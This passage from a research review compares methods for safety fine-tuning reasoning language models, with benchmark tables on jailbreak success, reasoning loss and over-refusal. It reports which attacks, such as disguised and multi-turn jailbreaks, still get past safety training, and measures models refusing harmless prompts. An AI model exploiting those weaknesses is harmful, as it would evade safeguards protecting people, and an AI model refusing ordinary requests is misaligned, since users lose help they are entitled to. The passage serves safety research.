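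The training works much like PolicyAlign, except that the reference copy of the model receives a note explaining the trap instead of a policy. Although the training has no refusal target, the rate of unsafe or controversial responses fell in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and by 9.2 points on average over all nine. The models also refused slightly fewer harmless XSTest prompts after training.

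The largest gains were on WildJailbreak. The table compares the traps with ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests and half sensitive but harmless ones. Lower values are better.

| Training | R1-distilled 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Reasoning traps | 72% | 64% | 47% |
| Safety examples | 83% | 74% | 65% |
| Traps, then safety examples | 73% | 53% | 41% |

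On the Strata-Sword benchmark, the safety examples worked better than the traps for all three models. But adding the traps before the safety examples worked better than using the safety examples alone in all nine combinations, by an average of 12.0 points.

Wang, Xu and colleagues' analysis of the traces suggests that when the traps were added to the safety examples, a safety rule decided the response before any harmful planning 14 to 16 points more often. The models identified the real request behind a disguise about as often as with safety examples alone, although the researchers had expected the traps to teach this skill. These results fit the idea that the models recognise harm but fail to act on it.

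The main caveat is that 681 of the 72,000 examples were safety-related questions, and the researchers never trained a model without them. That is under 1% of the data, but it is a lot if ten examples can change a model's behaviour. The count also leaves out some other sensitive content. The researchers ran each setting once, and the tests don't separate the effect of the questions from that of the training method.

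### Where small sets fall short

Models trained on small datasets do worst against attacks unlike anything in their training data. PAIR succeeded against STAR-1's 32B model 46% of the time, slightly more often than against the 7B model, so a larger student didn't help. PAIR succeeded 8% of the time against the 32B Tsinghua student, which was trained on about as many examples, but whose harmful prompts were all jailbreaks. This suggests that the kinds of prompt matter more here than the number.

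Yong and Bach reached a similar conclusion. They trained models on a minimal amount of safety reasoning about plainly worded harmful requests, then tested three simple attacks that the training had not covered. Training made the attacks less successful, but they still often worked. Training on the whole STAR-1 dataset gave similar results, so Yong and Bach recommend adding adversarial examples.

Even on WildJailbreak, In and colleagues found that models trained on STAR-1 complied with 36.4% to 51.2% of the prompts. Wang, Tu and colleagues had reported safe responses to at least 84.8%, but they scored responses with a guard model rather than a compliance judge. STAR-1 also improves safety much less in some newer models and other model families. *Beyond SFT* (2025), for instance, reports a safety gain of only 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny.

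Models trained on large safety datasets are vulnerable in long conversations too. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), attacks spread over several turns succeeded against SafeChain-trained models in two of ten trials at both 7B and 8B, four at 14B and five at 32B. Ten trials per model are too few to establish a trend with size. In the cunning-data experiments, the 5,000 safety examples lowered the rate of unsafe multi-turn dialogues by only 4 to 7 percentage points, from starting rates between 56% and 65%.

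Other languages remain largely untested. In and colleagues used only English requests and describe multilingual performance as an open question.

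## Long reasoning, short reasoning and plain refusals as training targets

Training on R1-ACT's three-sentence traces made student models about as safe as training on STAR-1's much longer ones, so it isn't obvious how much the reasoning in the training data contributes to safety. Researchers have tested this by shortening the traces, replacing them with one fixed sentence, or removing them. In reasoning models, short traces work about as well as long ones. Training on refusals without reasoning usually leaves the model unsafe or damages its other abilities. These tests rely mostly on requests whose harm is easy for a model to recognize once it checks, so the results may understate the benefit of long reasoning.

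### STAR-1 without its traces

Wang, Tu and colleagues deleted the reasoning from STAR-1's 1,000 examples, leaving only the prompts and answers. They trained three R1-distilled models and three ordinary chat models on each version. The table gives the average share of safe responses across four benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | STAR-1 with traces | STAR-1 without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
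| R1-distilled 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| R1-distilled 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B chat | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B chat | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B chat | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

All three reasoning models did worse without the traces. The 7B model's largest loss was on disguised requests, where its share of safe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 87.6% to 66.4%. The gap shrinks as the models get bigger. The researchers attribute this to size, but model family may also matter, since the 8B model is a Llama model and the other two are Qwen models.

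The likely reason is that a reasoning model opens almost every response with a trace, and examples without one don't teach it what the trace should contain. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained models on refusals with empty traces, the training added a check at the start of the response but did not change the reasoning that followed. If a model recognised the harm immediately, it left its trace empty and refused, but otherwise it could reason as usual and go on to help.

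A chat model has no such habit to fall back into, so plain refusals reinforce its earlier safety training. When it is trained with traces, it has to learn a new format from 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that this disrupts the earlier safety training through catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. That seems too strong, because the chat models trained with traces still became safer. The comparison also includes only safety scores. The Llama chat model trained without traces responded safely to 99.6% of WildJailbreak prompts, but a model that refused nearly everything would score equally well.

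### Short traces and templates

The Tsinghua study tested length more directly. Zhang and colleagues used the same pool of harmful prompts with four kinds of trace:

- **Long.** DeepSeek-R1 wrote these with the improved instruction described earlier. The responses average about 400 tokens.
- **Short.** GPT-4o considered the possible harm briefly before answering. These responses average about 155 tokens.
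- **Template.** GPT-4o went through eight fixed categories of harm, marked whether each applied, and drew a conclusion. These average about 175 tokens.
- **Empty.** The trace contains nothing, and the answer is always the same one-sentence refusal.

For the earlier request for a text message that tricks an elderly man out of his banking password, an invented short trace might run:

> The user wants a message that gets someone to hand over a banking password. That's fraud, and it would cost the victim money. I should refuse.

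An invented template trace, with some categories left out, would look more like a form:

> Harassment: no. Illicit: yes. Self-harm: no. Misinformation: yes. Privacy: yes. The request is unsafe, so I should refuse.

The 100 harmless examples in each training set kept R1's normal long responses. In the table, "attacks" is the average attack success rate over plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak, and "refused" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

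| Traces | 7B: attacks | 7B: LiveCodeBench | 7B: refused | Qwen3-14B: attacks | Qwen3-14B: LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-14B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% | 33.1% | 0.8% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 2.7% |
| Long | 6.7% | 34.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 59.0% | 10.7% |
| Short | 7.3% | 36.1% | 12.0% | 12.7% | 59.0% | 6.0% |
| Template | 4.0% | 33.7% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 63.9% | 14.7% |
| Empty | 63.3% | 31.9% | 10.0% | 1.3% | 25.9% | 4.0% |

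Short and template traces did about as well as long ones, and this also held for the R1-distilled 8B and 32B models. Over-refusal followed no clear pattern, since short traces caused more of it than long ones at 7B but less at 14B.

To find out why length mattered so little, Zhang and colleagues compared the three kinds of trace for a single request about making a poison. In all three, the model identified the request, checked it against some rule and settled on a response. In the long trace, it also considered other readings, such as that the user might just be curious. The researchers found that such additions rarely change the decision. They can also do harm, because a longer trace gives the model more chances to waver.

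The traces differed in teacher as well as length, because R1 wrote the long ones and GPT-4o wrote the others. The researchers tried other teachers with the 7B student. Short traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and long traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave an attack success rate of 14.7%. Changing the teacher roughly doubled the rate for both kinds of trace, so the teacher had more effect than the length.

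Empty traces gave much less consistent results. The 7B model became no safer and started refusing harmless prompts. Qwen3-14B resisted nearly every attack but lost more than half of its coding score. Attacks on the 32B R1-distilled model still succeeded 26.7% of the time, and its MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, while its coding score held steady.

Qwen3 models have a built-in mode for answering without reasoning. Training on empty traces may have caused Qwen3-14B to use that mode whenever it received a harmful request and on many coding problems. It evidently still reasoned about mathematics, since its AIME score stayed at 80.8%.

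### Plain refusals and the safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave a name to the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and the model has paid a safety tax if Δ is negative.

Huang and colleagues measured the tax for two sets of 1,000 harmful requests: a sample from SafeChain, which has long traces, and their own DirectRefusal set, where every trace is "I should not answer this question!" The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model. The second column gives the share of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that drew a harmful answer.

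| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| After SafeChain sample | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three reasoning tests than the chat model had before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores much less, but it also reduced harmful answers much less. On a second model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers at all.

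DirectRefusal's fixed sentence is even shorter than the Tsinghua study's short traces. More importantly, it never mentions the request, so a student can learn to write it without checking anything. Neither training set included harmless prompts, which might have discouraged this. Some of the refusals also have doubtful value. In one published example, a user asks what the "f word" is in Spanish, and the paper counts an answer as harmful.

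The size of the tax probably depends partly on the training settings. Huang and colleagues used the high learning rate discussed earlier and found a clear loss with SafeChain, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found almost none. The difference in loss between the two training sets is more informative than either loss alone, because Huang and colleagues used the same settings for both.

SafeChain's control experiment shows a similar trade-off with answers that have no reasoning traces. Training on GPT-3.5's answers made the 7B student much safer on StrongREJECT, and it responded safely to 96.8% of WildJailbreak prompts, but its LiveCodeBench score fell by more than half. The 8B student did slightly better on both safety benchmarks, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 40.4% to 17.4%.

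The loss was mostly on hard problems. On HumanEval, a set of simpler programming tasks, the 7B student improved from 39.0% to 62.2%, almost as much as it did with SafeChain's traces. This would make sense if the student had stopped reasoning, because short programs need less of it.

It would also explain why answers without traces worked so much better here than in the Tsinghua study. Jiang and colleagues credit GPT-3.5's strict moderation, but more than half of their prompts were harmless, and the answers to those had no traces either. The student could therefore learn to skip reasoning for every request. The Tsinghua students were trained on long traces for harmless prompts, so their training still encouraged reasoning whenever they didn't recognize a prompt as harmful.

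### Skipping the reasoning at run time

Jiang and colleagues also changed the length of the models' reasoning without training them. In one test, described earlier, they forced responses to begin with an empty trace. In a second, they supplied a finished one-sentence trace stating that the model could answer without much thinking. In a third, they kept the model reasoning whenever it tried to stop, until it had tried ten times or written 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses from two R1-distilled models.

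| Reasoning | 7B: StrongREJECT | 7B: WildJailbreak | 32B: StrongREJECT | 32B: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.4% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Empty | 99.7% | 89.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| One sentence | 94.2% | 64.0% | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Extended | 42.2% | 52.0% | 76.4% | 58.8% |

The models mostly refused plain harmful requests after the supplied sentence, even though it states that the model can answer. This fits the earlier suggestion that their ordinary reasoning makes them less likely to refuse.

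But length can't be the whole problem, because extended reasoning was also safer than normal reasoning. The researchers suggest that the extra text gives the model a chance to reconsider. They found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones, but a detailed harmful answer takes more words than a refusal. By contrast, *SafeRBench* (2025) found that longer and more complex responses were weakly associated with lower risk.

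Skipping the reasoning for every request would make a model worse at difficult maths and science questions. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the same family of models. With an empty reasoning trace, the 14B model's AIME score fell from 70.0% to 13.3%, and the 32B model's fell from 63.3% to 30.0%. On GPQA, they lost 15 and 13 points respectively. A developer would therefore want to skip the reasoning only for harmful requests, which the model would have to identify before it starts reasoning.

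Many models may already do something close to this. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Once the first fifth of a trace was fixed, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. The written reasoning often appeared to reverse the decision, but about 74% of these apparent reversals came when the outcome was already settled.

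Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning on and off. The models made the same decision either way on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning made a difference, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models became more likely to comply, and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, became more likely to refuse.

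Predicting a decision doesn't prove that the model has made it, because the prompt contains most of the clues. The results also don't carry over easily to R1-distilled models, whose responses change much more when they skip their reasoning. Still, the results make it harder to assume that a thoughtful-looking trace produced the refusal.

### Training the decision or the opening words

If the start of a response matters most, it may be enough to train that part. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, took this furthest with a method called PreSafe, which trains the model to decide before it writes anything:

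1. A safe model, such as the same reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, responds to a set of prompts, and the researchers record which ones it refuses.
2. They train BERT, a small older language model, to predict those refusals. It then assigns each training prompt a probability p′ that a safe model would refuse.
3. They attach a small predictor to the reasoning model. It reads the model's activations for the prompt, before the trace begins, and gives its own probability p.
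4. They train the predictor and the model together, so that p moves closer to p′. The model also learns to refuse harmful prompts directly and to reason as usual about harmless ones.

The total loss is

L = L_task + λ L_align, where L_align = −mean[ p′ log p + (1 − p′) log(1 − p) ].

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and λ sets how much the safety decision counts. Training updates the reasoning model's weights along with the predictor's, so the model's internal representation of a prompt comes to carry more information about whether to refuse. The researchers discard BERT and the predictor after training.

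The 7B R1-distilled model's attack success rate fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongREJECT and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak. With λ set to zero, which leaves plain refusals for harmful prompts and normal reasoning for harmless ones, the rates were 11.2% and 53.6%. Plain refusals were therefore enough for most direct requests but not for disguised ones, much as in the STAR-1 test without traces. The early decision signal accounted for most of the drop on WildJailbreak. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning scores stayed close to the original model's.

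The main drawback is over-refusal. The 7B model refused 11.4% of 500 everyday requests, up from 4.0%. The requests came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and were not chosen to look dangerous, so the refusal rate on borderline prompts could well be higher.

For harmful prompts, SAFEPATH trains the student to begin its reasoning with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning untrained. The 7B model needed 400 prompts and about four minutes of training, compared with nine hours for SafeChain on the same hardware. Its harm rate on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 10.4%, and PAIR's success rate from 66.3% to 27.5%. Its AIME score didn't change, but its GPQA score fell by 3.6 points.

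Even without training, adding the phrase to the start of every trace lowered the 7B model's StrongREJECT harm rate to 14.8% and left its average reasoning score almost unchanged. A similar reminder at the end of the trace was much less effective, by 30 points for this model. This supports the idea that intervention is more useful early in the trace.

The wording of the opening made a large difference. Jeung and colleagues trained the 8B model on two other openings, one stating that the request is harmful and the other that the model can't answer for safety reasons.

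| Opening phrase | Harm rate on BeaverTails | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.2% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| Think about safety first | 7.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| The request is harmful | 2.7% | 47.6% | 30.0% |
| Can't answer for safety reasons | 2.0% | 75.8% | 36.7% |

All three phrases sometimes appeared on ordinary math problems. "Let's think about safety first" did little damage there, since the model could briefly consider safety and then solve the problem. The other two phrases are verdicts, and in one example both made the model refuse a currency-exchange problem. DirectRefusal's fixed sentence is also a verdict, which may explain part of its large safety tax.

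*SafeKey* places the important moment slightly later, in what it calls the key sentence. Reasoning models usually begin by restating the request, and the key sentence, which comes next, tends to show whether they will treat the request as dangerous or as a task to complete. The researchers checked 30 responses by hand from an R1-distilled 8B model trained on STAR-1 and found a key sentence in every one.

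The restatement often contains enough information for the model to recognise a jailbreak. The researchers collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on the STAR-1 model and asked the same model to judge the requests from the restatements alone. It correctly judged 80.4% of the requests to be harmful, although it had complied with all of them. The test included only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the model would judge a harmless request to be harmful.

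*SafeKey* trains on full STAR-1 traces and the dataset's 915 harmless examples, and adds two objectives late in training. One uses small predictors, much like PreSafe's, to strengthen the safety signal in the model's activations before the key sentence. The other hides the user's prompt and trains the model to write the key sentence from its restatement of the prompt alone, so that it learns to use its own interpretation of the request.

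For the 7B student, the rate of harmful responses to WildJailbreak fell from 42.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 22.4%. The success rate of attacks spread over several turns fell less, from 44.8% to 37.8%. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse also fell, from 77.2% to 70.4%. Some of the added safety may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request.

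### Requests that might need longer reasoning

In most of these tests, the model only has to identify whether a request is harmful and respond accordingly. The Tsinghua study's test questions had plainly harmful aims, and its jailbreaks only disguised those aims with a pretext. Long reasoning adds little once the model has identified the harmful aim.

Longer reasoning could matter more when the harm isn't stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models almost always refused harmful requests that were stated outright, but refused only 40% to 60% on average when they had to infer the harmful aim from the context. More reasoning at run time increased refusals but did not close the gap.

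In a second kind of request, the answer depends on the details of a rule. Suppose a manager asks for help writing to an insurer about an employee's illness. Whether the model should help depends on what the employee has agreed to, what the insurer needs and which details the letter would reveal. A template with a line for privacy would flag the request but wouldn't resolve these questions. STAR-1's policies have clauses for such cases, but its prompts are clear-cut and rarely require them.

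*RAPO* (2026) argues that a one-sentence safety judgement is unreliable for complex attack prompts, because a long trace about other matters can outweigh it. It therefore recommends more safety reasoning for more complex requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that the three safest of the 32 models it compared were all reasoning models, and attributes their safety to their ability to reason and reflect. But two of the three were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, whose safety may come from how OpenAI trained them.

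None of the comparisons between long and short training traces used requests where the harm has to be inferred or the rule has exceptions. Fu and colleagues varied how much finished models reasoned, which doesn't show what sort of traces a student model should learn from. The missing experiment would train matched student models on long and short traces from the same teacher, then test them on both kinds of request.

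## Fitting the dataset to the model being trained

The effect of a reasoning trace also depends on the model trained on it. Training on STAR-1 made an R1-distilled 7B model much safer but barely changed IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny. In other tests, training on traces unlike a model's own output lowered its scores in mathematics and code. Researchers often attribute both problems to a mismatch between the training text and the model. This mismatch does seem to reduce reasoning ability somewhat, mostly in small models or under heavy training, but it explains differences in safety less well.

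### The same traces on different models

In *Beyond SFT*, researchers at Michigan State University and IBM fine-tuned several models on the same datasets. They measured safety with AttaQ, which uses a reward model to score answers to adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench, which measures refusals across 314 kinds of risk. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. R2D-R1 is a set of reasoning traces from an earlier project on defending against jailbreaks.

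| Training set | R1-distilled 7B: AttaQ | R1-distilled 7B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | Qwen3-8B: AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The researchers describe the gains from SafeChain and R2D-R1 as marginal or negative. That is true of SafeChain, but R2D-R1 raised the 7B model's AttaQ score by 0.19. SafeChain made Qwen3-8B much less safe. Lee and colleagues also found this on StrongREJECT, where the model's rate of harmful responses rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. SafeChain's students tend to end up about as safe as their teacher, so training can make a student less safe if it starts out safer than the teacher.

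STAR-1 raised Granite's AttaQ score by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the 7B model. The researchers attribute the difference to the 7B model's earlier training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote STAR-1's traces. Granite had no such training, and it also has a different architecture, which combines a transformer with another kind of network, Mamba.

To check this, they measured how likely each model found STAR-1's text. For each example, the measure takes the K% of tokens that the model considered least likely and averages their negative log-probabilities:

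Min-K% = −(1/|E|) Σ_{t∈E} log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where E is the set of those tokens. A low value means that even the more surprising parts of the text were fairly predictable. With K set to 60, the 7B model had lower values than Granite. The measure was designed to detect text that a model has seen in training, and the researchers interpret low values as memorization. But DeepSeek released the 7B model before STAR-1 existed, so the result more likely reflects familiarity with R1's style.

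Granite's higher starting score is the obvious alternative explanation, but this can't be a simple ceiling effect because Granite had room to improve. It finished below the 7B model's 0.76, so it must have started below about 0.74, and an ordinary Qwen chat model scores around 0.9 in several of AttaQ's categories.

Still, models that start at that level seem hard to improve by any method. Reinforcement learning, the remedy the researchers propose, added only about 0.05 on Granite and 0.08 on Qwen3-8B, but 0.41 on the 7B model. Unfamiliar text can't explain that pattern, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. The comparison is even clearer on AIR-Bench, where Qwen3-8B started at only 0.40. The 7B model gained 0.22 more than Qwen3-8B from STAR-1 and 0.22 more from reinforcement learning. Most of the difference in their gains therefore seems to come from the models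 themselves.

The training method can also make a good dataset look unsuitable. When Lee and colleagues trained on STAR-1, the rate of harmful responses to StrongREJECT fell from 54.0% to 3.5% for the R1-distilled 8B model, but only from 63.6% to 47.9% for the 7B model. DeepSeek had trained both models on the same R1 outputs, so STAR-1's traces should resemble what each already produces. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7B model on STAR-1 and got safe responses to 99.7% of StrongREJECT prompts. Lee and colleagues had used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and this may not have changed the 7B model's behavior enough.

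### How unfamiliar text can damage reasoning

The proposed mechanism follows from how SFT works. If the student gives the next token in an example probability p, the loss for that token is −log p. Training raises the token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) with a force proportional to

1 − p.

Suppose a trace begins with "Hmm". For a student that gives this word probability 0.95, the loss gradient on the word's logit has magnitude 0.05. For one that gives it probability 0.05, the magnitude is 0.95, which is 19 times as large. The loss treats words that determine whether the model refuses the same as words that only reflect the teacher's style. The student uses the same weights for mathematics and code, so many large updates towards the teacher's phrasing can change how it reasons about those too.

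Lee and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, to measure familiarity. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 7.35 on STAR-1's text and 1.55 on the traces it wrote for ThinkSafe. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 14% and 65%.

They also separated the change that safety requires from the change that the teacher's style adds. Let p be the student's distribution of responses to a request, α the share of those responses that pass a safety filter, and p⁺ the student's distribution over the ones that pass. If r is the distribution of the training responses, all of them safe, then

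KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

The first term is unavoidable. If a quarter of the student's responses are safe, it equals log 4, or about 1.39. The second term is zero only if the training responses match the safe ones the student would have written anyway. An outside teacher usually adds to this term even on harmless prompts, where the student had little to learn. But the equation measures how far the target is from the student, and a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean worse performance in mathematics.

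Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had Qwen3-1.7B and the R1-distilled 1.5B model write safety data, then trained each on the other's. Qwen3's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on the R1-distilled model's data, but by only 0.5 points after training on its own. Imitating a weaker reasoner's mistakes can't fully explain the larger drop, which left Qwen3 at about 42%, well below the R1-distilled model's own score of 54%.

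Liu and colleagues compared a student model's predictions with those of a copy instructed to refuse, to see which tokens push the student to change. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference, and 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. Many were function words or punctuation. Both sets of predictions came from the same model, so using a different model as the teacher would probably add more stylistic differences.

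They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on one kind of token at a time. Training only on tokens that turned the model towards checking the request raised its safety score from 54.4% to 89.3% and lowered its reasoning score from 62.8% to 62.1%. Training only on tokens for which both copies predicted the same word gave a safety score of 79.3% and a reasoning score of 60.5%. These results fit the proposed mechanism, but the difference in reasoning is small compared with the variation between runs. Training on the supposedly irrelevant tokens also made the model much safer, so the categories don't separate safety from style cleanly.

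Liu and colleagues found that training on full STAR-1 traces lowered average reasoning scores by 5.5 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.0 for Qwen3-4B and 0.4 for the R1-distilled 7B model. A mismatch with R1's style could explain this pattern, but so could size, since the smaller models lost more. Results for Qwen3-8B suggest that size matters a good deal. Qwen3-8B is no closer to R1 than the smaller Qwen3 models are, yet STAR-1 left its AIME and GPQA scores intact in *Beyond SFT* and raised its average reasoning score by 2.5 points in Lee and colleagues' tests.

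### Rewriting traces in the student's own words

If unfamiliar wording does the damage, a developer could keep a dataset's content and change its style. This is the idea behind Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR), which Xie and colleagues introduced in February 2026. It has three steps:

1. The student receives a trace from an existing dataset and rewrites it in its own words, keeping the same decision. It rewrites the answer separately.
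2. A filter looks for two kinds of failure. In "overthinking", the student keeps writing and hasn't finished after 5,000 tokens. In "meta-thinking", it discusses the rewriting task when it should be doing it, which the filter detects from words such as "rephrase". If a rewrite fails, the original text goes back in.
3. The student trains on the result with ordinary SFT.

For N examples, with request xᵢ, trace z̃ᵢ and answer ỹᵢ after rewriting and filtering, the loss is

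L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(z̃ᵢ, ỹᵢ | xᵢ).

The main student was s1.1-7B. Before training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows its averages after training on each dataset.

| Dataset | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: rewritten | Safe responses: original text | Safe responses: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
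| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning with little loss of safety, although the student still finished 9 to 16 points below its starting score. On s1.1-32B, the reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal and to 60.1% with the rewritten version. The rewritten version also led to fewer safe responses to WildJailbreak, 82.0% compared with 91.6% for the original.

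These results don't show that familiarity caused the improvement. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence in every trace, and R1-ACT's harmful examples all end with the same sentence. Rewriting breaks up that repetition, so the student has less of a formula to carry over into mathematics. Rewriting recovered only 3.4 points for STAR-1, whose long traces R1 wrote individually.

The rewritten traces also aren't quite the student's natural reasoning. The student sees the text to rewrite but not the user's request, and it writes in the style it uses for paraphrasing. In one STAR-1 example about breaking into a safe, R1 works through the request and cites section 5 of the policy on crime. The student's version drops the section number and sets out a "Safety Decision" and a "Response Plan", terms taken from the rewriting prompt. It reads more like a memo than a reasoning trace, but it passed the filter.

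Xie and colleagues support their explanation with a second experiment, in which they trained the model on 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied the share that the model had rewritten. As that share rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to MATH-500 problems became more like those it gave before training. But a model that has started refusing mathematics problems will give answers unlike its earlier ones, so this similarity may be another measure of the damage. Perplexity measured before training is a better test of whether the mismatch comes before the damage.

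The set-up probably made the losses look larger too, because the learning rate was high and the reasoning tests allowed only 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together. In a run with added weights and a lower learning rate, the model trained on rewritten DirectRefusal gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its score before training. The model from the matching run on the original text had exactly the same scores as the untrained model on all three refusal benchmarks. That training may not have taken effect, so comparing the two runs provides little evidence about rewriting. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most tests on 7B models and did not try the method with reinforcement learning.

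### Four teachers, one student

Zhang and colleagues tested four teachers on the R1-distilled 7B model, using the long and short traces described earlier. If familiarity mattered most, R1 should be the best teacher for this model. "Reasoning" is the average score on MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench, and "attacks" is the average success rate over plain requests and two jailbreaks.

| Traces | Teacher | Reasoning | Attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
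|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 58.4% | 63.3% | 0.8% |
| Long, no instruction | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.8% | 38.0% | 2.7% |
| Long, no instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 30.0% | 8.0% |
| Long, improved instruction | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Long, improved instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.3% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Short | GPT-4o | 59.7% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Short | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.0% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

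No teacher noticeably lowered the average reasoning score. Code scores were four to five points lower with Gemini than with R1, but AIME scores were higher, and both tests are small. R1 was not consistently better for safety either, since Gemini's traces gave better safety results when the teachers were given no instruction.

The difference in learning rates between the two studies could explain why this result appears to contradict the DGR results. A developer who can train at a low learning rate may have little need to rewrite a dataset.

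### When the student's own text is not enough

Training a student on text it wrote itself can still reduce its reasoning ability. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that fixed examples are part of the problem. As the student's weights change, it would no longer write the same responses, but SFT keeps pushing it to reproduce them.

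Their alternative, OPSA, trains the student on responses it writes during training. It works like PolicyAlign, but gives the reference copy of the model an instruction suited to harmful or harmless prompts instead of a policy. The table gives average scores on five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. All three methods used SafeChain's prompts and updated all the model's weights.

| Student | Before training | SafeChain's traces | Own fixed traces (ThinkSafe) | New responses (OPSA) |
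|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% | 39.1% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 61.2% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 73.0% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

The average loss was 4.5 points with SafeChain's traces, 3.5 with the student's own fixed traces and 0.4 with new responses under OPSA. Using the student's own traces instead of SafeChain's therefore reduced the loss by about one point, and switching to OPSA reduced it by another three. The R1-distilled 1.5B model, however, lost more with its own fixed traces than with SafeChain's. The smallest model was the most vulnerable, and its score on the HumanEval coding test fell from 43.9% to 26.2% with SafeChain.

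OPSA changes more than the timing, so fixed text may not account for all three points. It trains on the full set of next-token probabilities, which contains more information than a single chosen word. The researchers also picked its refusal instruction from 30 candidates. They found that the student and the instructed copy disagreed mainly in the first ten tokens of a response. OPSA changes little where the two already agree, whereas SFT trains on every token.

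### Newer students

Tests of these datasets on reasoning models released in 2026 are hard to find. *EOPSA* and *Beyond Safe Answers* both appeared in September 2026 but use R1-distilled and Qwen3 models from 2025.

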